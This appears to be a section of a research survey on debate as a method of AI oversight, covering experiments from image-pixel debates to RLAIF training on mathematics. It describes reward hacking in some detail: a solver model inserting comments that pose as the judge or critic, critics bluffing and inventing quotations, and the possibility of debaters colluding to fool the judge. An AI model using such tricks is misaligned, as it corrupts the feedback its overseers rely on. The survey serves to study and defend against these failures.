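Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, because language models in 2018 were not good enough to debate in words. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six bright pixels picked at random. In each game, two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge.

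| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the second-to-last column, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. In the last column, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image, each in a separate game. Making the liar commit to a digit at the start improved accuracy by 14 to 26 percentage points, which supports the rule that debaters may not change their answers.

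When a dishonest debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a dark area where an 8 would have a line.

In this experiment, a search program chose each pixel for the debaters after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and checking how the judge would respond. This approximates perfect play, but the debaters did not learn anything. The judge stayed fixed too. Irving and colleagues thought that training it together with the debaters would be a bad test, because this requires the correct answers and debate is meant to work without them. They compared debate only with random pixels, so the experiment does not show whether a single debater choosing all the pixels would have helped the judge as much.

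### Training debaters on hidden stories

In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described training language models to debate. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story that the judge could not read, without seeing the other's argument. The winner's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer, and the loser received an equal penalty. Meanwhile, the researchers trained the judge on the correct answers.

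On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that learned from the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. The gain came from training the judge. The debaters also learned to win more often, but stronger debaters did not clearly make any one version of the judge more accurate.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to find that training the debaters made the judge more accurate. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to debate over two turns and kept the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, fixed. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate from each one, used the judge's final confidence to estimate which speech was better, and trained the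 model to prefer that speech. This part of the training did not require knowing the correct answers.

During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants also became more persuasive with training. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and 50% by the end, but its accuracy did not improve.

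The judge was as accurate after one turn of a debate, when neither debater had seen the other's argument, as after two. Averaged over all stages of training, it was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two consultants arguing for opposite answers, and 77% after a debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge reading a case for each side, and rebuttals added little.

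Training against an opponent seemed to affect what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models with a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that had done best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but this was much less true of the consultants (0.51). The consultants had probably learned to exploit quirks of the original judge.

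### Training against a weaker judge

The judge in those experiments could not see the story, so it needed the debaters' quotations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the judge see the whole problem. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rates outputs in place of people. The team was from Google DeepMind and included some of the researchers who compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks in 2024.

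They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. One model played both roles:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
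3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the share against her.

In the main comparison, Alice trained without Bob. In another, a program set her rewards by checking her answers against the correct ones, to show roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback. In the other conditions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

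They tracked reward hacking with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

Suppose Alice answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, and the judge accepts 65 of her right answers and 10 of her wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. Alice then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts all 70 right answers and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95 and the MCC falls to 0.35, although she solves no more problems than before.

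Similarly, when Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob, the MCC held steady for much longer, and her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without Bob.

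The two-point difference between the peaks is small, and the statistical analysis overstates its certainty by treating several answers to the same problem as independent. Accuracy did not fall after its peak, which is the more useful result because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy is highest and so cannot stop training at that point.

Alice also trained more slowly under debate, because Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two players stable and used half of each batch to train Bob. This may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. However, when they matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, neither player seemed to improve much after about 40% of training, which suggests that play had stabilised.

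Without Bob, Alice's tricks were blatant. She inserted comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's tricks carried over easily to new problems, probably because the same trick can fool a judge on any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

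### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob also learned tricks. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. The researchers then limited his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

Even with the limit, Bob quibbled over the wording of problems and sometimes wrote in bold type. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because he earned a reward only when the judge voted against Alice.

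In a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty matters little because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. They accept that Bob may bluff as long as Alice's answers improve. They are less comfortable with the word limit, since it could also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

In a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the final speech, when its opponent could no longer reply. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more correct solutions. Yet answer accuracy kept rising and ended higher than in training without a critic. These results are only suggestive because they come from a single random seed.

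Judge accuracy and answer accuracy can diverge like this because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of answers are right, the judge's verdict is correct just 42% of the time, but a right answer still earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. A lenient judge who accepts every right answer and 95% of wrong ones is correct 81% of the time, but rewards right and wrong answers almost equally, so training does very little to improve the model.

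Kenton and colleagues also tested whether an extra round would help a weaker judge. They weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Over training, this judge's MCC held up best when Alice could reply to Bob, less well with only Bob's critique, and worst with no critic. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the original judge, her reply didn't help. Extra rounds therefore seem to help most when the judge can't work through the problem itself. However, Bob often invented quotations in his critiques to the weaker judge.

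### Whether the critic has to learn

In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the model it criticises. Experiments by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, suggest otherwise.

The group imitated training with *best-of-n selection*, in which a model writes many answers and the one that scores highest with the judge is the one that counts. Suppose a pool holds $N$ answers and we draw $n$ of them at random, putting each back before the next draw. The answer with rank $r$, counting up from the lowest score, is the best one drawn with probability

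$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite answer has a 2% chance of being selected if $n = 1$ and an 18% chance if $n = 10$. Raising $n$ therefore increases the pressure to win, and the researchers could raise $n$ for each player separately.

One experiment used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and weaker models served as judges. Choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the chosen solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

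Selecting the most damaging critiques, however, made no measurable difference to accuracy. An ordinary critique gave nearly all the benefit, which is surprising for a method that relies on competition between two players.

The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-n selection puts only moderate pressure on the solver, and a fixed critic may be good enough until long training exposes its blind spots. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it cannot reveal a trick that spreads across questions, such as posing as the judge. The critics in this experiment had no private reasoning, and they often raised several false objections before finding a real error, by which point the judge distrusted them. The measurements also became noisier as the pressure on the critic increased, so a small benefit remains possible.

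### A judge that keeps learning

Most of these judges stayed fixed while the debaters were optimised against them. A 2026 variation on the image experiment compared fixed judges with judges that kept learning. It divided each image into 36 squares and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one player chose a label and all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of the squares to undermine the first player's label.

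The experimenters varied how strongly the players optimised for winning by having them pick at random from the top-ranked options instead of always taking the best one, a method called *quantilisation*. The weakest players picked squares at random, and the strongest played perfectly.

The fixed judge had learned from randomly chosen squares. As the consultant became stronger, the consultant's label was right less often on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 percentage points. In debate, the first player's accuracy at full strength was between 4 points below and 2 points above its starting level. On five of the six sets, the judge's own accuracy with a consultant rose at first, as the consultant picked more informative squares, and then fell as the consultant began to pick misleading ones.

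With players at full strength, the chosen label was 5 to 23 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. But debate was never more than 3 points more accurate than the weakest players, whose label amounts to an average of the judge's opinions over every possible set of four squares. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first player away from rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. The results on mathematics are similar in that Bob mostly preserved the judge's performance over training but did not improve it.

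In the other version, the judge trained on the games it was judging and on the correct labels. It also saw the first player's label. The table gives its accuracy against perfect or nearly perfect players. The figure for debate is a range because the experimenters tried three scoring rules.

| | Handwritten digits | Altered images of clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two turns | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
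| Debate, four turns | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. The judge had learned to accept most of the labels it was given, while catching enough lies to make honesty the better strategy. Spreading the same four squares over four turns instead of two made the judge less accurate, and the experimenters had no clear explanation for this.

This result does not show that training the judge makes debate unnecessary. The judges learned from correct labels, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming would be available. The images were also unusually easy to judge from random evidence, because four random squares often reveal what an image shows. A question about a book's plot can rarely be answered from four random lines.

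### Tasks and protocols still to test

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed them to measure reward hacking. Research plans, summaries and value judgements have no answer key, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges would find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on such tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models on these tasks and using the judgements of a stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of known answers. Even in mathematics, the researchers scored only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still counted as correct.

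Tests with dishonest debaters have also been mild. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. A model that had acquired a dishonest aim during earlier training might be harder to correct. Debate also depends on both debaters trying to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that misaligned models could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

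Few experiments have trained or optimised debaters to win under the protocols designed to resist obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to play both sides of prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. The players settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they argue that the model's small size is not the only cause. But before training, the model sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so a lack of basic ability could explain much of the failure. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the correct answers to subclaims, whereas in the original protocol it learns from the game's payoffs.
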